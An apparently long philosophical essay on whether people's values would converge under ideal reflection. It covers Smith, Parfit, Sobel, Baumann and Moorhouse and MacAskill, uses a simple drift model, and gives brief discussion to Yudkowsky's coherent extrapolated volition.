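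Caligula is easy to make coherent because he has only one aim. An actual tyrant who loves his daughter can ask why other people's daughters matter less. Real people therefore have more to reason from, but they also have more conflicts to resolve, and coherence does not always determine how. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* imagines a diner who judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and also that she ought to choose the salad over the soup. She holds both judgments equally weakly, and neither connects to anything deeper. The paper uses her as an objection to Street, whose view seems to imply that she has no reason to choose either dish. Her case also shows that coherence can require someone to give up at least one of two judgments without determining which.

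The eccentrics show that coherent people could have wildly different ends, but they don't show that many people would. Street also used them against moral realists. She argued that if there are independent moral truths, humans are probably as hopeless at recognising them as Caligula is, much as someone who buys a lottery ticket has probably lost. *moral lottery* (2011), a blog post on this argument, replies that every lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, but nobody has to treat every possible system of values as equally likely to be true. Nobody has to assume that a reflective person is as likely to end up counting grass as caring about friends, either. Predicting where people will end up requires knowing what guides their reflection.

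### What would explain agreement

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that when scientists come to agree, the best explanation often includes the fact that things are as they believe. For example, two laboratories with no contact will both find that mercury boils at about 357 °C at normal pressure, and they agree because it does boil at that temperature. A laboratory that gets 300 °C will keep running into trouble until someone finds the fault. Williams saw no coherent hope of explaining agreement on general ethical claims this way.

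He allowed that people might come to agree, but he thought this would be because of something like common needs or similar institutions, rather than because ethical facts had guided them there. He took seriously the idea that facts about human nature could support a particular way of life if people came to accept it without coercion, but he doubted that these facts would show that one way of life was best.

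Yudkowsky draws a similar contrast in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. When a belief is wrong, "reality hits back" because predictions based on it fail, but an agent's goals aren't tested this way. Someone who wants to fill the world with paperclips and someone who wants to fill it with music can both predict the weather perfectly, and each may be content with their goal after reflection.

Gibbard's account of human beings as products of evolution supports the same point. If he decides that he ought to help a man in need, although he will gain nothing from it, a complete biological story about him would include his reaching that conclusion. It might also explain why creatures like him have such thoughts, but it would not include the fact that his conclusion was right. If everyone on Earth reached the same conclusion, natural selection and the pressures of living together would explain that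 too, without reference to whether they were right. Gibbard still regards the moral question as real and important. He thinks it is a question about what to do and how to feel about it, which science does not try to answer.

Williams's contrast removes one reason to expect agreement in ethics, the one that makes agreement in chemistry unsurprising, but it does not predict disagreement. Parfit, who hoped for moral agreement, instead compared ethics to mathematics, where people agree even though numbers do not cause anyone to reach the right answer.

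### Why present agreement may not last

Almost everybody agrees that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many moral disputes turn out to be about the likely consequences of a policy. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill deny that this shows people share the same basic values and need only sort out the details. The research organisation Forethought published both works.

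They first argue that people mostly agree about instrumental goods such as health and wealth, but will agree less once they have them and must decide what they are for. A hedonist's ideal life might become unvarying bliss in which a person hardly wants anything. Someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants would see less value in that life as it became more blissful, because the person would have few desires left to satisfy.

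Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people listing improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists begin with curing the easily curable diseases and then ending extreme poverty, and they might match for a very long time. Eventually they reach an item where one person's best future rules out the other's. Even the current agreement is incomplete, because most people have no view on many of the questions that would divide them.

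Pressure may also explain part of the agreement. People with very unusual moral views risk disapproval, others are less willing to trade or cooperate with them, and groups with such views risk being coerced. Over time, people come to believe what they once only professed. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If moral agreement depends on such pressures, it could weaken when the pressures ease.

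Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start in the same place and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but that doesn't show they will be close after a hundred miles. If their straight paths differ by one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 2.8 kilometres apart after a hundred miles.

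Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect people to agree about ethics, even if everyone could consult AI systems that reason about it better than any human. They expect such advice to remove many factual errors and obvious mistakes in reasoning, but people would still start from different convictions and want to reflect in different ways. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong.

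Many people might not want to follow the advice anyway. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they could no longer justify putting their partner's interests above a stranger's, but they will probably still buy the present. People also may not understand the adviser's reasons. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare explaining them to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

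### Open questions in ethics

Moorhouse and MacAskill base much of their case on what they call "free parameters", questions that a moral view has to answer but that facts and consistency do not settle. They argue that if there are no independent moral truths, people who start from different intuitions have no reason to answer all these questions the same way.

Their main example is two people, Leah and Omar, who have both become classical utilitarians. Leah and Omar no longer value beauty, virtue or achievement for their own sake, and they agree that the best world is the one with the most happiness minus suffering. They already agree far more than philosophers have, but not enough to know what to build.

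Leah and Omar first have to agree on what happiness is. Leah might think of it as a particular kind of feeling, and Omar as any experience that a person likes while having it. Then they need to know which brains, or other physical structures, produce the most happiness from a given amount of resources. Much of this is factual, so full information would help. But even if they knew exactly which experience each structure produces, they would still have to decide which experiences are best, and Leah might favour deep calm while Omar favours rapture.

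Leah and Omar cannot just try every experience and compare. Some are of kinds nobody has ever had, and some would make a person into someone else. Even if they could try them all, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, on an anti-realist view no objective quality of the experiences would show how valuable they are. Leah and Omar could appeal to the preferences all humans share, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an enormous haystack. As with the rival versions of perfect pleasure, the disagreement is serious only if each thinks the other's favourite is worth much less than their own.

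People who are not utilitarians have even more to settle. They may have to decide what makes a life go well, whether anything matters besides how well lives go, and how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. If they think extra amounts of some good matter less and less, they also need to know how fast its value declines. As a rough illustration, if two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions, they have a 35% chance of agreeing on all of them. With fifty questions, the chance is about 0.5%. This exaggerates the problem if the questions are linked, because settling one may make the answers to several others obvious.

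### Open questions about how to reflect

Many anti-realists think people can be mistaken about value, because they can fail to want what they would want under better conditions. Carlsmith calls one version of this view "idealizing subjectivism". It holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would favour it under ideal conditions. *On the limits of idealized values* explains that the words "and because" are essential. A realist could accept that a fully informed person would favour what is valuable, because full information includes information about what is objectively valuable. An idealizing subjectivist, by contrast, thinks the person's attitudes make it valuable.

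Moorhouse and MacAskill see a dilemma in deciding which conditions for reflection are ideal. If one process of reflection is objectively correct, the subjectivist has accepted the kind of independent standard that subjectivists usually distrust. If each person may choose the process, that choice is another thing that can vary between people.

Two people who start with the same convictions can reach different conclusions if they use different methods of reflection. Imagine that Ruth and Sam both believe that everyone's interests matter equally, and that they may spend more on a partner's birthday than on a stranger's. When they notice the tension, Sam gives up the belief about birthdays because he trusts simple general principles more than his reactions to particular cases. Ruth trusts her reactions more, so she gives up the principle. Both are now consistent, but each thinks the other rejected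 the better evidence. They could reflect on which method is best, but they would need a method for that too.

People also differ in how far from their present values they are willing to let reflection take them. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question session, Moorhouse says some people think a great future must have recognisably human values, while others think it must be radically different. Centuries of honest moral inquiry might lead to a future that the first group sees as empty, even though nothing in it is morally offensive. The second group would worry if the inquiry had changed very little.

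### How far apart people might drift

A simple model illustrates how reflection could lead people to different answers, though its numbers come from arithmetic, not from measurements of real people. Ruth and Sam start at the same point on a line that represents possible moral views. At each step of reflection, each of them independently moves one unit left or right, with equal chances. Each person's move adds 1 to the average squared gap between them, so after n steps the typical gap (the square root of that average) is √(2n). It is about 14 units after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. The typical gap keeps growing, but it takes a hundred times as many steps to become ten times as large.

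Adding a resting point, which could be a moral truth or simply a view that suits human nature, limits how far apart people drift. If its pull reduces each person's distance from it by 10% before each random move, the typical gap levels off at about 3.2 units. If Ruth and Sam had started 100 units apart, about half a unit of that difference would remain after 50 steps. With a pull of only 1%, the typical gap levels off at about 10 units.

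| Steps taken by each person | Typical gap, no pull | Typical gap, 1% pull | Typical gap, 10% pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 14 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 10 | 3.2 |

After ten steps, a weak pull has made almost no difference. If people have taken only the first few steps, their present closeness is very weak evidence of whether they will keep drifting apart. This supports Moorhouse and MacAskill's point about how little reflection there has been, but it also means that nobody can infer from people's present positions that there is no pull.

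The third version has two resting points and no randomness. The line runs from −100 to 100, and each step doubles a person's distance from the middle until they reach one of the ends, where they stay. Ruth starts 0.1 units to the right of the middle and Sam 0.1 to the left. After ten steps they are at opposite ends, 200 units apart. A neighbour who started at 90 ends up in the same place as Ruth, despite starting about 450 times as far from her as Sam did. If Ruth and Sam had started half as far apart, they would have reached opposite ends only one step later.

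Real reflection differs from the model in at least two ways. First, people talk to one another, so an argument that moves Ruth often moves Sam in the same direction. If they take 90% of their steps together, the typical gap after 10,000 steps falls from 141 to about 45, though it still grows without limit. Second, people's steps follow consistent habits. Ruth consistently trusts her reactions to cases and Sam consistently trusts principles, so they are more like people walking in slightly different directions than people wandering. After a hundred miles, the straight lines that differed by one degree ended 2.8 kilometres apart, whereas two people who took a new direction at random after every metre would typically be about 570 metres apart. Lasting differences in method could therefore divide people more than accidents do.

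How far apart reflection leaves people depends on whether it has a resting point, whether it has only one, and how strongly it pulls people there. How much the remaining gap matters depends on how much difference people can tolerate. A gap of 3.2 units is harmless if Ruth would be happy with any world within ten units of her own ideal, but serious if she would be happy only with worlds within one unit.

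### The reply from shared human nature

Shared human psychology might lead people toward the same answers. Yudkowsky defended a version of this idea in a 2008 essay on "the psychological unity of humankind", drawing on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. A complex organ depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If an organ needed ten separate genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Natural selection can therefore build complex machinery only out of genes that nearly everybody has. This applies to the brain too, so the machinery behind fear, joy, friendship and a sense of fairness should be much the same in everyone, apart from differences between the sexes and fairly simple variations.

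Humans' shared psychology is a good reason to think that they resemble one another far more than any of them resembles Caligula. It may also explain why people can usually understand strangers' values, even when they reject them. However, a shared psychology does not have to produce the same values. Children everywhere have the same capacity for language, and they grow up speaking thousands of different languages. If moral reflection responds to upbringing and experience in a similar way, people could still reach many different conclusions.

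Carlsmith accepts that people have similar bodies, genes, minds and ways of absorbing a culture, but he objects that nobody has shown these similarities are enough to make their values converge. The argument from extremal Goodhart sets no minimum on how different two sets of values must be, so it is unclear why it should apply between humans and machines but not between two humans. He calls robust convergence between people a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and suggests that people who believe it without a defence should ask whether it is wishful thinking.

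Carlsmith applies Yudkowsky's reasons for distrusting the values of artificial minds to humans. Yudkowsky thinks that many different goals are stable under reflection, and that reality does not correct a mind for settling on the wrong one. His colleague Nate Soares expects the first artificial minds to be messy tangles of parts, whose behaviour will depend on exactly how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human minds seem like messy tangles too, and asks which part of the argument doesn't apply to them. People do start closer to one another than to a machine, but he asks how close they must be for reflection to lead them to the same answers.

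He also mentions that many people mainly want good things for themselves, their families and their communities. Two perfect egoists could have identical psychologies and still be in conflict, because each wants things to go well for a different person. Their shared machinery wouldn't lead them to agree unless reflection also made them more impartial, which is another empirical claim that needs evidence.

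None of this shows that people will diverge, and Carlsmith does not say that it does. He thinks many of the assumptions behind the pessimistic argument are questionable. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the stronger claim that if only a very narrow range of futures is any good, shared human preferences are too vague to guide everyone into it. Something in the world itself would have to draw people there, such as a much stronger argument for the correct view, or a value in good experiences that anyone who had them would be inclined to recognise. But that would probably also draw non-human intelligent beings. So Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more likely that minds of every kind would tend to agree, or that hardly any would, than that humans would agree only with one another. This argument depends on the range being narrow. If a wide range of futures is good enough, people may need only rough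 agreement, and a common human nature might provide that.

### Acting only on the wishes that agree

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a goal for an extremely powerful AI that allowed for the possibility that people's reflective wishes might differ. Under this proposal, called "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

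Agreement in Yudkowsky's sense depends on how strongly and clearly people would hold a wish, not just how many would hold it. In his example, a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might fail because 10% had a strong and clear preference against it. He also wanted the AI to need broad agreement to act, but much less to hold back.

He allowed for reflection that fails to settle even within one person. He used "muddle" for wishes that contradict one another, and "spread" for extrapolated wishes that could come out in several ways, depending on chance or on details nobody can predict. Wishes of either kind would count for less. Someone who starts near the middle of the line with two resting points would have a lot of spread if small accidents could push them to either side.

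The proposal gives Leah and Omar a partial answer. Both would want the AI to cure diseases and stop wars, so it would. Leah would oppose filling the universe with rapture and Omar would oppose filling it with calm, so it would do neither. If people's values diverge as much as Moorhouse and MacAskill fear, they would agree mostly about instrumental goods, so the AI would act mostly on those and leave the largest questions alone. This protects Leah and Omar from each other's ideals. But the result is not neutral for them, because both are utilitarians who regard every unused galaxy as an enormous loss. Both might prefer to divide the galaxies between them.

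Under the proposal, the AI also needs a method of extrapolation before it can find out what anyone would want. Yudkowsky's answer was to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they themselves would want. But Ruth and Sam, who already disagree about whether to trust principles or cases, might want the AI to use different methods.

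## The case that good reasoning brings people together

Ruth and Sam might disagree even about how to work out what they would want, but some philosophers think they would agree if they reasoned well enough. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that there are no reasons to act unless fully rational people would come to have the same desires, and that we can have some confidence that they would. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that people would have similar moral beliefs under ideal conditions. He also argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories imply that the same acts are wrong.

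### Smith's argument

Smith wanted to reconcile three ideas: that morality is objective, that people who believe they ought to do something are normally moved to do it, and that, as David Hume held, belief never moves anyone without a desire. He proposed that a woman who believes it is desirable to help her neighbour believes that she would want to help if she were fully rational. That is a belief about a matter of fact. But if she holds it without wanting to help, her belief and her desires don't fit together, and becoming more rational would tend to give her the desire.

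The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. Something is desirable for its own sake, and gives people a reason to bring it about, only if they would want it for its own sake once their beliefs and desires were beyond rational criticism.
2. If a person could be fully rational without a certain desire, having that desire is arbitrary, and arbitrary desires do not make anything desirable. So there are reasons to act only if all fully rational people would want the same things.
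3. Moral argument tends to bring people to agree. The best explanation is that they are discovering moral truths, which are far from obvious but which reasoning alone can reveal.
4. So we can have some confidence that fully rational people would want the same things, and that there really are reasons to act.

Smith took most of his account of full rationality from Bernard Williams. On this account, a man who wants to leave his job and keep bees is fully rational only if he knows everything relevant about beekeeping and his job and believes nothing false. He must also imagine both lives vividly and notice if he could keep bees at weekends. Smith added that the man must not be depressed or apathetic, and that his desires must form a coherent and justified whole.

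The agreement Smith had in mind must include every possible rational being, not just everyone alive. Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that even if every actual person wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, their agreement would be an accident, since other possible people might want something else. Smith must therefore hold that even Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula is not fully rational.

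People can still like different drinks. Smith prefers beer to wine, and he allowed that his preference gives him a reason to order beer, just as a wine drinker's preference gives them a reason to order wine. He treated each person's preference as part of their circumstances. He and the wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the bar that serves good wine, so they share a desire about what to do in each situation.

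### Sobel's objections

In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) accepts that this is a good way to handle tastes, but points out that not all preferences are tastes. He borrows Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Someone who dislikes spinach is usually willing to eat it if he comes to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty doesn't want to be cruel even if he comes to enjoy it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal because he applies it even to situations in which he would no longer hold it.

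Smith therefore needs fully rational people to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then to have the same ideals. Sobel mentions that some people want to be well dressed even if they later stop caring about clothes, while others treat fashion as a taste. The first group may not think dressing badly is immoral or irrational. For Smith to be right, full rationality must either remove even personal ideals like this one or require everyone to share them.

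The distinction matters for Leah and Omar, the two utilitarians who disagreed about the best kind of happiness. If calm and rapture are matters of taste, they can agree that Leah should have calm and Omar should have rapture. If each has an ideal for what should fill the universe, they disagree, and nothing in Smith's account of full rationality seems to decide between them. They can both know all the facts, imagine both experiences vividly, be in good spirits and have perfectly coherent desires. Sobel argues that Smith's conditions concern how people deliberate, not what they end up wanting, so Smith needs some further reason to expect them to want the same thing. This does not prove that Leah and Omar would still disagree.

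Sobel also rejects the claim that there are no reasons without agreement. Smith had argued that if reasons depend on each person's own desires, two people who disagree about whether there is a reason to do something may be talking about different things. Sobel replies that they can be talking about the same person's reasons. Two sisters who disagree about whether their brother has a reason to emigrate may be disagreeing about what he would want if he thought it through. One of them is mistaken, just as one of them would be if they disagreed about how red wine affects his body.

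Smith's claim also implies that if fully rational beings would not all want the same things, nobody has a reason to avoid pain. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, since a person in pain seems to have a reason to stop it without first finding out what every other possible being would want. Smith could reply that reasons exist wherever rational people would agree, even if they would disagree about other things. But then agreement about pain would establish nothing about beauty, virtue or knowledge.

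A blog post called *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends Smith by comparing desires with beliefs in logic and mathematics, which people can assess without observation. The post supposes that such a belief is true if everyone would hold it after making all their beliefs of this kind coherent, informed and unified. It then argues that we have as much reason to expect coherent desires to converge as coherent beliefs in these subjects. This is a fair challenge to someone who trusts reasoning in mathematics but dismisses it in ethics. But people who distrust Smith's definition of the desirable can also distrust the similar definition of mathematical truth. They may think mathematicians agree that there are infinitely many primes because somebody proved it from premises they all accept, whereas Leah and Omar have no such proof.

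### How people came to agree

Smith supported the third step with history. People once had entrenched disagreements about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights, and moral argument helped to end many of them. He inferred that today's disagreements might end the same way.

Sobel thinks much of this agreement had other causes. People often accepted bad arguments, were in no position to object, or found the speaker persuasive for reasons unrelated to the argument. Many already shared a culture and a moral vocabulary. If two people call an act "cruel", for example, they already agree about a good deal, and argument may only help them notice it. Sobel says Smith needs cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

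Religion makes such cases harder to find. Smith agreed with Parfit, who wrote in 1984 that belief in God had held back moral reasoning and that non-religious ethics was still at a very early stage. Sobel replies that religious authority accounted for an overwhelming amount of past moral agreement. If Parfit is right, that agreement is poor evidence of what people would conclude without religion.

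Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (2019), describes several other ways people can come to agree. In 1936 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif had people in a dark room judge how far a spot of light seemed to move. Their answers varied widely at first but grew closer together once they had to give them in front of a group. Hassan suggests that they were afraid of standing out, and that people have even more reason to fear this when others are judging their character.

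People may also adopt a moral rule because they need a shared one, just as a football team needs everyone to wear the same colour but may not mind which. Or they may give in to political pressure, as the Mormon Church did over polygamy. Similarly, from the seventh century onwards, many non-Muslims under Islamic rule had a financial reason to convert because they had to pay a special tax.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that explanations of this kind rely too much on coincidence. He thinks opinion has become more liberal on many issues in many countries, and that the simplest explanation is that liberalism is correct. Hassan replies that a single social cause could produce a broad trend. Nietzsche, for instance, thought the weak promote equality to protect themselves from the strong. If so, people might apply equality more widely as they find new ways for it to protect them, whether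 or not equality is good.

Hassan thinks the mere possibility of such explanations defeats Smith's argument. This seems too strong, because an alternative explanation needs some evidence before it can compete with a good one. But Smith has to show that argument caused most of the agreement, and a list of things people now agree about doesn't show this. The examples also provide little evidence about whether people can agree on the ultimate good, because a hedonist, a Catholic and a follower of Kant can all be persuaded that slavery is wrong without changing their minds about what is good for its own sake.

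### Smith's later view

Thirty years later, Smith said his attempt to show that rational people would converge had failed. He still thought morality requires them to converge, but no longer thought his original argument gave a good reason to expect it.

Smith illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon, named after the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent reasoners. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up with coherent utilitarian beliefs and desires, and Shcanlon with coherent contractualist ones. If one of them is not fully rational, he must have relied on a premise he shouldn't have believed. But to identify that premise, we would have to know what is desirable, which is what Smith had hoped to learn by asking what fully rational people would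 want. In 1994 he tried to exclude people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now concedes that he had no way to identify these people without first assuming who was right.

Smith's new argument starts from the idea of an agent, a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. He thinks agents, like parasites, belong to a kind with its own standard of success. A parasite is a better parasite if it gets more nourishment from its host, and an agent is a better agent if it reliably does what it has most reason to do. An ideal agent would do so in every situation, and not by luck.

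An agent's own choices or other people could stop him from getting what he wants. A man of 20 might spend the money he will need at 60, or his neighbour might lock him in a cellar. He will avoid both if his desires happen to fit with those of his older self and his neighbour, but that depends on luck. His success is more secure if all ideal agents have two desires. The first is that everyone be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires. The second is not to interfere with anyone who is doing so, unless that person is interfering with others. Smith concludes that anyone who lacks these two desires is open to rational criticism, and that every possible reflective agent has reason to help others and not to interfere with them.

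The argument no longer depends on Singer's and Scanlon's moral premises. But a tyrant with a loyal army might get what he wants very reliably. Smith would answer that the tyrant depends on remaining more powerful than everyone else. This is true, but the tyrant might accept that risk. He could also admit that he is a poor example of an agent and ask why that should bother him, since a tapeworm that takes nothing from its host is a poor example of a parasite but has no reason to take more.

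Even if the argument succeeds, it gives people only two shared desires, both about people's ability to pursue whatever else they want. Leah and Omar could have both desires and still disagree about calm and rapture. Their agreement not to lock each other in cellars would be valuable, but it would not settle what the ultimate good is.

### Parfit's ideal conditions

Parfit cared about agreement for a different reason. He thought people recognise moral truths by intuition, and that this would be hard to believe if others had very different intuitions under ideal conditions. He would then have to suppose that only he and those who agreed with him could recognise the truth, and he asked, "How could we be so special?"

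He therefore claimed that people would have sufficiently similar beliefs about morality and reasons if four conditions held:

- everyone knew all the relevant facts, apart from facts about morality and reasons themselves;
- everyone used the same moral concepts;
- everyone understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully;
- no distorting influence affected anyone's judgment.

Each condition removes a familiar source of disagreement. Maria and Thomas, for instance, might disagree about euthanasia partly because they mean different things by "killing". Parfit needed only enough agreement to make it reasonable to trust moral intuition. His claim is a prediction about conditions that nobody has met, so he supported it partly by examining why people disagree now. He was particularly worried by disagreements between moral philosophers, who have thought about the questions longest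 and are less likely to have made simple mistakes.

### Three theories that agree about acts

Much of the first volume of *On What Matters* tries to remove the best-known of these disagreements. Kantians hold that people should follow principles that everyone could will everyone to accept. Rule consequentialists hold that people should follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Contractualists like Scanlon hold that people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit revised each theory to deal with objections to it, and then argued that the first leads to the second:

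1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. (This is Parfit's revised Kantian theory.)
2. People can rationally choose whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
3. Some principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
4. From an impartial point of view, everyone has most reason to choose those principles.
5. Nobody has other reasons, such as self-interest or love for their family, that decisively outweigh these impartial reasons. So everyone could rationally choose the principles that would make things go best.
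6. There are no significantly different principles that everyone could rationally choose.
7. So everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best.

One of Parfit's cases helps explain the fifth and sixth steps. A rising tide has stranded one person on one rock and five people on another, and a rescuer has time to reach only one rock. The person alone on her rock could rationally choose a principle that tells the rescuer to save her. Parfit thinks she could also rationally choose a principle that tells the rescuer to save the larger number, because saving five lives is impartially better than saving one. The five have no comparable reason to choose a principle that saves her, since it is worse both for them and impartially. So the principle of saving the larger number is the only one that all six could rationally choose.

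Parfit added that if there is only one set of principles that everyone could rationally choose, it is very likely that nobody could reasonably reject them, which is the test contractualists use. He wrote that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists "are climbing the same mountain on different sides", and he called the view that combines all three the Triple Theory. It holds that an act is wrong when it violates principles that would make things go best, that are the only ones everyone could rationally choose, and that nobody could reasonably reject.

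The fifth step is the easiest to resist. The person alone on her rock may think she has decisive reason to save her own life. *Konvergenz und regulative Funktion*, a German article on Parfit, argues that his result depends on his view that reasons come from what is objectively valuable, and that it will not persuade those who reject this view. Someone who thinks reasons come from desires will say that a person who doesn't care about strangers has no reason to choose the principle that saves them. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, adds that philosophers from all three traditions have accused Parfit of misrepresenting their view and favouring one of the others.

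The word "best" in the third step raises another difficulty for anyone looking for the ultimate good. A hedonist and someone who also values knowledge and friendship could both accept the Triple Theory but disagree about which principles it requires. They would need to agree about what is good before they could apply it.

### Agreement about acts and disagreement about explanations

Baumann grants, for the sake of argument, that the three theories imply the same verdict on every act. He objects that they would still differ on why acts are right or wrong. Suppose a man promises his dying mother that he will look after her dog, then gives it away after she dies. On all three theories, he may have acted wrongly. The consequentialist says things go best when people keep promises like this. The Kantian says he acted on a principle he could not will everyone to accept, and the contractualist says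 his mother could reasonably reject any principle that allowed what he did.

Parfit might answer that these are three ways of saying the same thing. Baumann thinks someone would have to show this, because philosophers define the theories partly by their explanations. A Kantian who decided the act was wrong only because of its consequences would no longer be a Kantian.

Baumann compares the three theories to rival scientific theories that fit the same evidence. In Copernicus's time, the available observations did not settle whether the Earth or the Sun was at the centre. Baumann also borrows an example from the philosopher James Ladyman, in which a passenger waiting for a late train wonders whether the engine has failed, the driver is ill or a signal is broken. Each explanation fits everything she knows, so she cannot tell which is true.

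Some philosophers of science use such cases to argue against scientific realism, and Baumann makes a similar argument about ethics. If two moral theories fit all the evidence equally well but their explanations contradict each other, they cannot both be true, and we have no reason to believe one over the other. So we should not regard either as true. Parfit wanted to defend moral realism by removing disagreements about acts, but people also used those disagreements to choose between theories. If Baumann is right, removing them makes it harder to find out which theory is correct.

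The comparison with science is weaker in one way, because the passenger can ask a guard and later astronomers found evidence that Copernicus did not have, whereas no new example of an act will decide between the three moral theories if they agree about every possible act. But people also have beliefs about what is good, and the comparison is stronger if these count as evidence. A world of blissful creatures without friends or knowledge might seem good to one person and empty to another, even before anyone asks which acts would bring it about. Simplicity might also favour one theory. Baumann accepts that other realists could use such evidence, but doubts that Parfit would want to, because it would show that one theory is right and the other two are wrong.

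Parfit held that if people would agree under ideal conditions about which acts are wrong, this is enough to show that they can recognise some moral truths, even if they would not agree about why those acts are wrong. That seems reasonable, since a doctor can know that a drug works even if nobody knows why. But such agreement would still leave people without an agreed account of what is good for its own sake.

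If Ruth and Sam agreed about every act, including what to do with 20 billion galaxies, neither would have to fear the other's ideal future, even if their reasons differed. That would remove much of the danger from value fragility. But the Triple Theory is about which acts are wrong, so Ruth and Sam could agree that two ways of using the galaxies are permissible and still disagree about which would be better.

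### Whether the ideal conditions assume the answer

Agreement is easy to guarantee by definition. A hedonist could say that nobody has reasoned properly until they become a hedonist, and it would follow that everyone who reasons properly agrees. Sobel points out that Smith's claim is interesting only because Smith did not build agreement into his definition of proper reasoning. Parfit's conditions should not build it in either.

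People can meet Parfit's condition about knowing the facts without already agreeing on moral questions. For example, they can find out how a drug affects patients without agreeing about euthanasia. This is less clear for his condition that people use the same concepts. If someone says that agony is not bad in itself, Parfit could reply either that she is mistaken or that she doesn't mean what other people mean by "bad". If he always gives the second reply, no disagreement about agony can count against his view.

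The condition about distorting influences causes the most trouble. Maria may think that Thomas's religious upbringing distorts his judgment about euthanasia, while Thomas may think that Maria's judgment is distorted because she grew up among people who care too much about independence and find it humiliating to need help. Each explanation sounds convincing to someone who already thinks the view it explains is wrong.

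We can exclude some influences on people's judgment without deciding who is right. If Thomas owned a chain of nursing homes, Maria could object without assuming anything about euthanasia, because people with money at stake also misjudge things that anyone can check, such as the value of their own houses. Exhaustion, drunkenness and wishful thinking also lead people to misjudge such things. But Shinger and Shcanlon may both be free of all these influences and still disagree completely.

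So the ideal conditions can be stated without assuming the answer, but then there is less reason to think that they would produce agreement. Adding a requirement to start from credible moral premises would make agreement more likely, but somebody has to decide which premises are credible. Parfit could still be right that people would agree under the more neutral conditions. He would need evidence from cases in which people met those conditions at least roughly. (In *Moral Realism without Convergence*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath denies that moral realists need any but trivial claims about convergence.)

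### Believing without being moved

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *Convergence and Compromise* that even if everyone came to believe the same moral truth, they might not act on it. If moral realism is true, the correct view may be very far from what anyone wants. Learning it might be like learning that people ought to give away nearly everything they own, or do something much stranger.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. According to Kauppinen's *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation* (2013), internalists think that a moral opinion must make some difference to what a person is motivated to do, at least in suitable conditions, while externalists think that a genuine moral opinion need not make any.

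Moorhouse and MacAskill's worry is simplest if externalism is true, meaning that someone can believe they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. A man could be convinced by an argument that he ought to give a third of his income to charity, never find a mistake in it, and still spend the money on a boat. If everyone were like him, people could agree completely about morality and still live much as they do now.

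If internalism is true, he can't believe the argument without being moved by it at least a little. But if he suspects beforehand that a lecture on charity would make him want to give up the boat, he can stay at home. People might avoid moral inquiry for the same reason, and so never come to agree. Those who do learn the truth may also find that the new motive is weaker than their old ones, since internalists usually claim only that a moral belief gives some motivation.

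A person can avoid the truth only if he guesses where an argument is going, and someone who grew up with a belief never had the chance. The externalist version of the worry doesn't depend on foresight, so it seems more serious.

Smith's fully rational people would want whatever they believed was desirable, because it would be incoherent for them not to. Real people are often incoherent in this way, and many have no general wish to do whatever is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Alice, who wants to help the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. If she learned that something else was better, she might keep helping the poor, because she cares about them and not about doing what is best. The discovery would change what she does only if she also cared about doing good, whatever that turned out to be.

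A weak wish to do good might be enough if people were rich enough. Someone who already has everything she wants for herself gains little from another million pounds, so even a slight concern for others could decide how she spends it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this argument has some merit, but they note that billionaires don't currently behave this way. They estimate that billionaires have about $16 trillion in total, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. Some people also want things for themselves without limit, such as more galaxies or more monuments than a rival has. But billionaires don't all believe the same moral truth, so their giving is only weak evidence of how people who did believe it would use their money.

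## The case that pleasure and pain show everyone the same good

Michael Smith and Parfit hoped that good reasoning would lead people to agree, but many hedonists rely on experience instead. A Roman shepherd and a modern accountant have led very different lives, but both know how a toothache feels and how it feels when it stops. If these feelings show that pain is bad and relief is good, everyone has the same direct evidence about at least one ultimate good.

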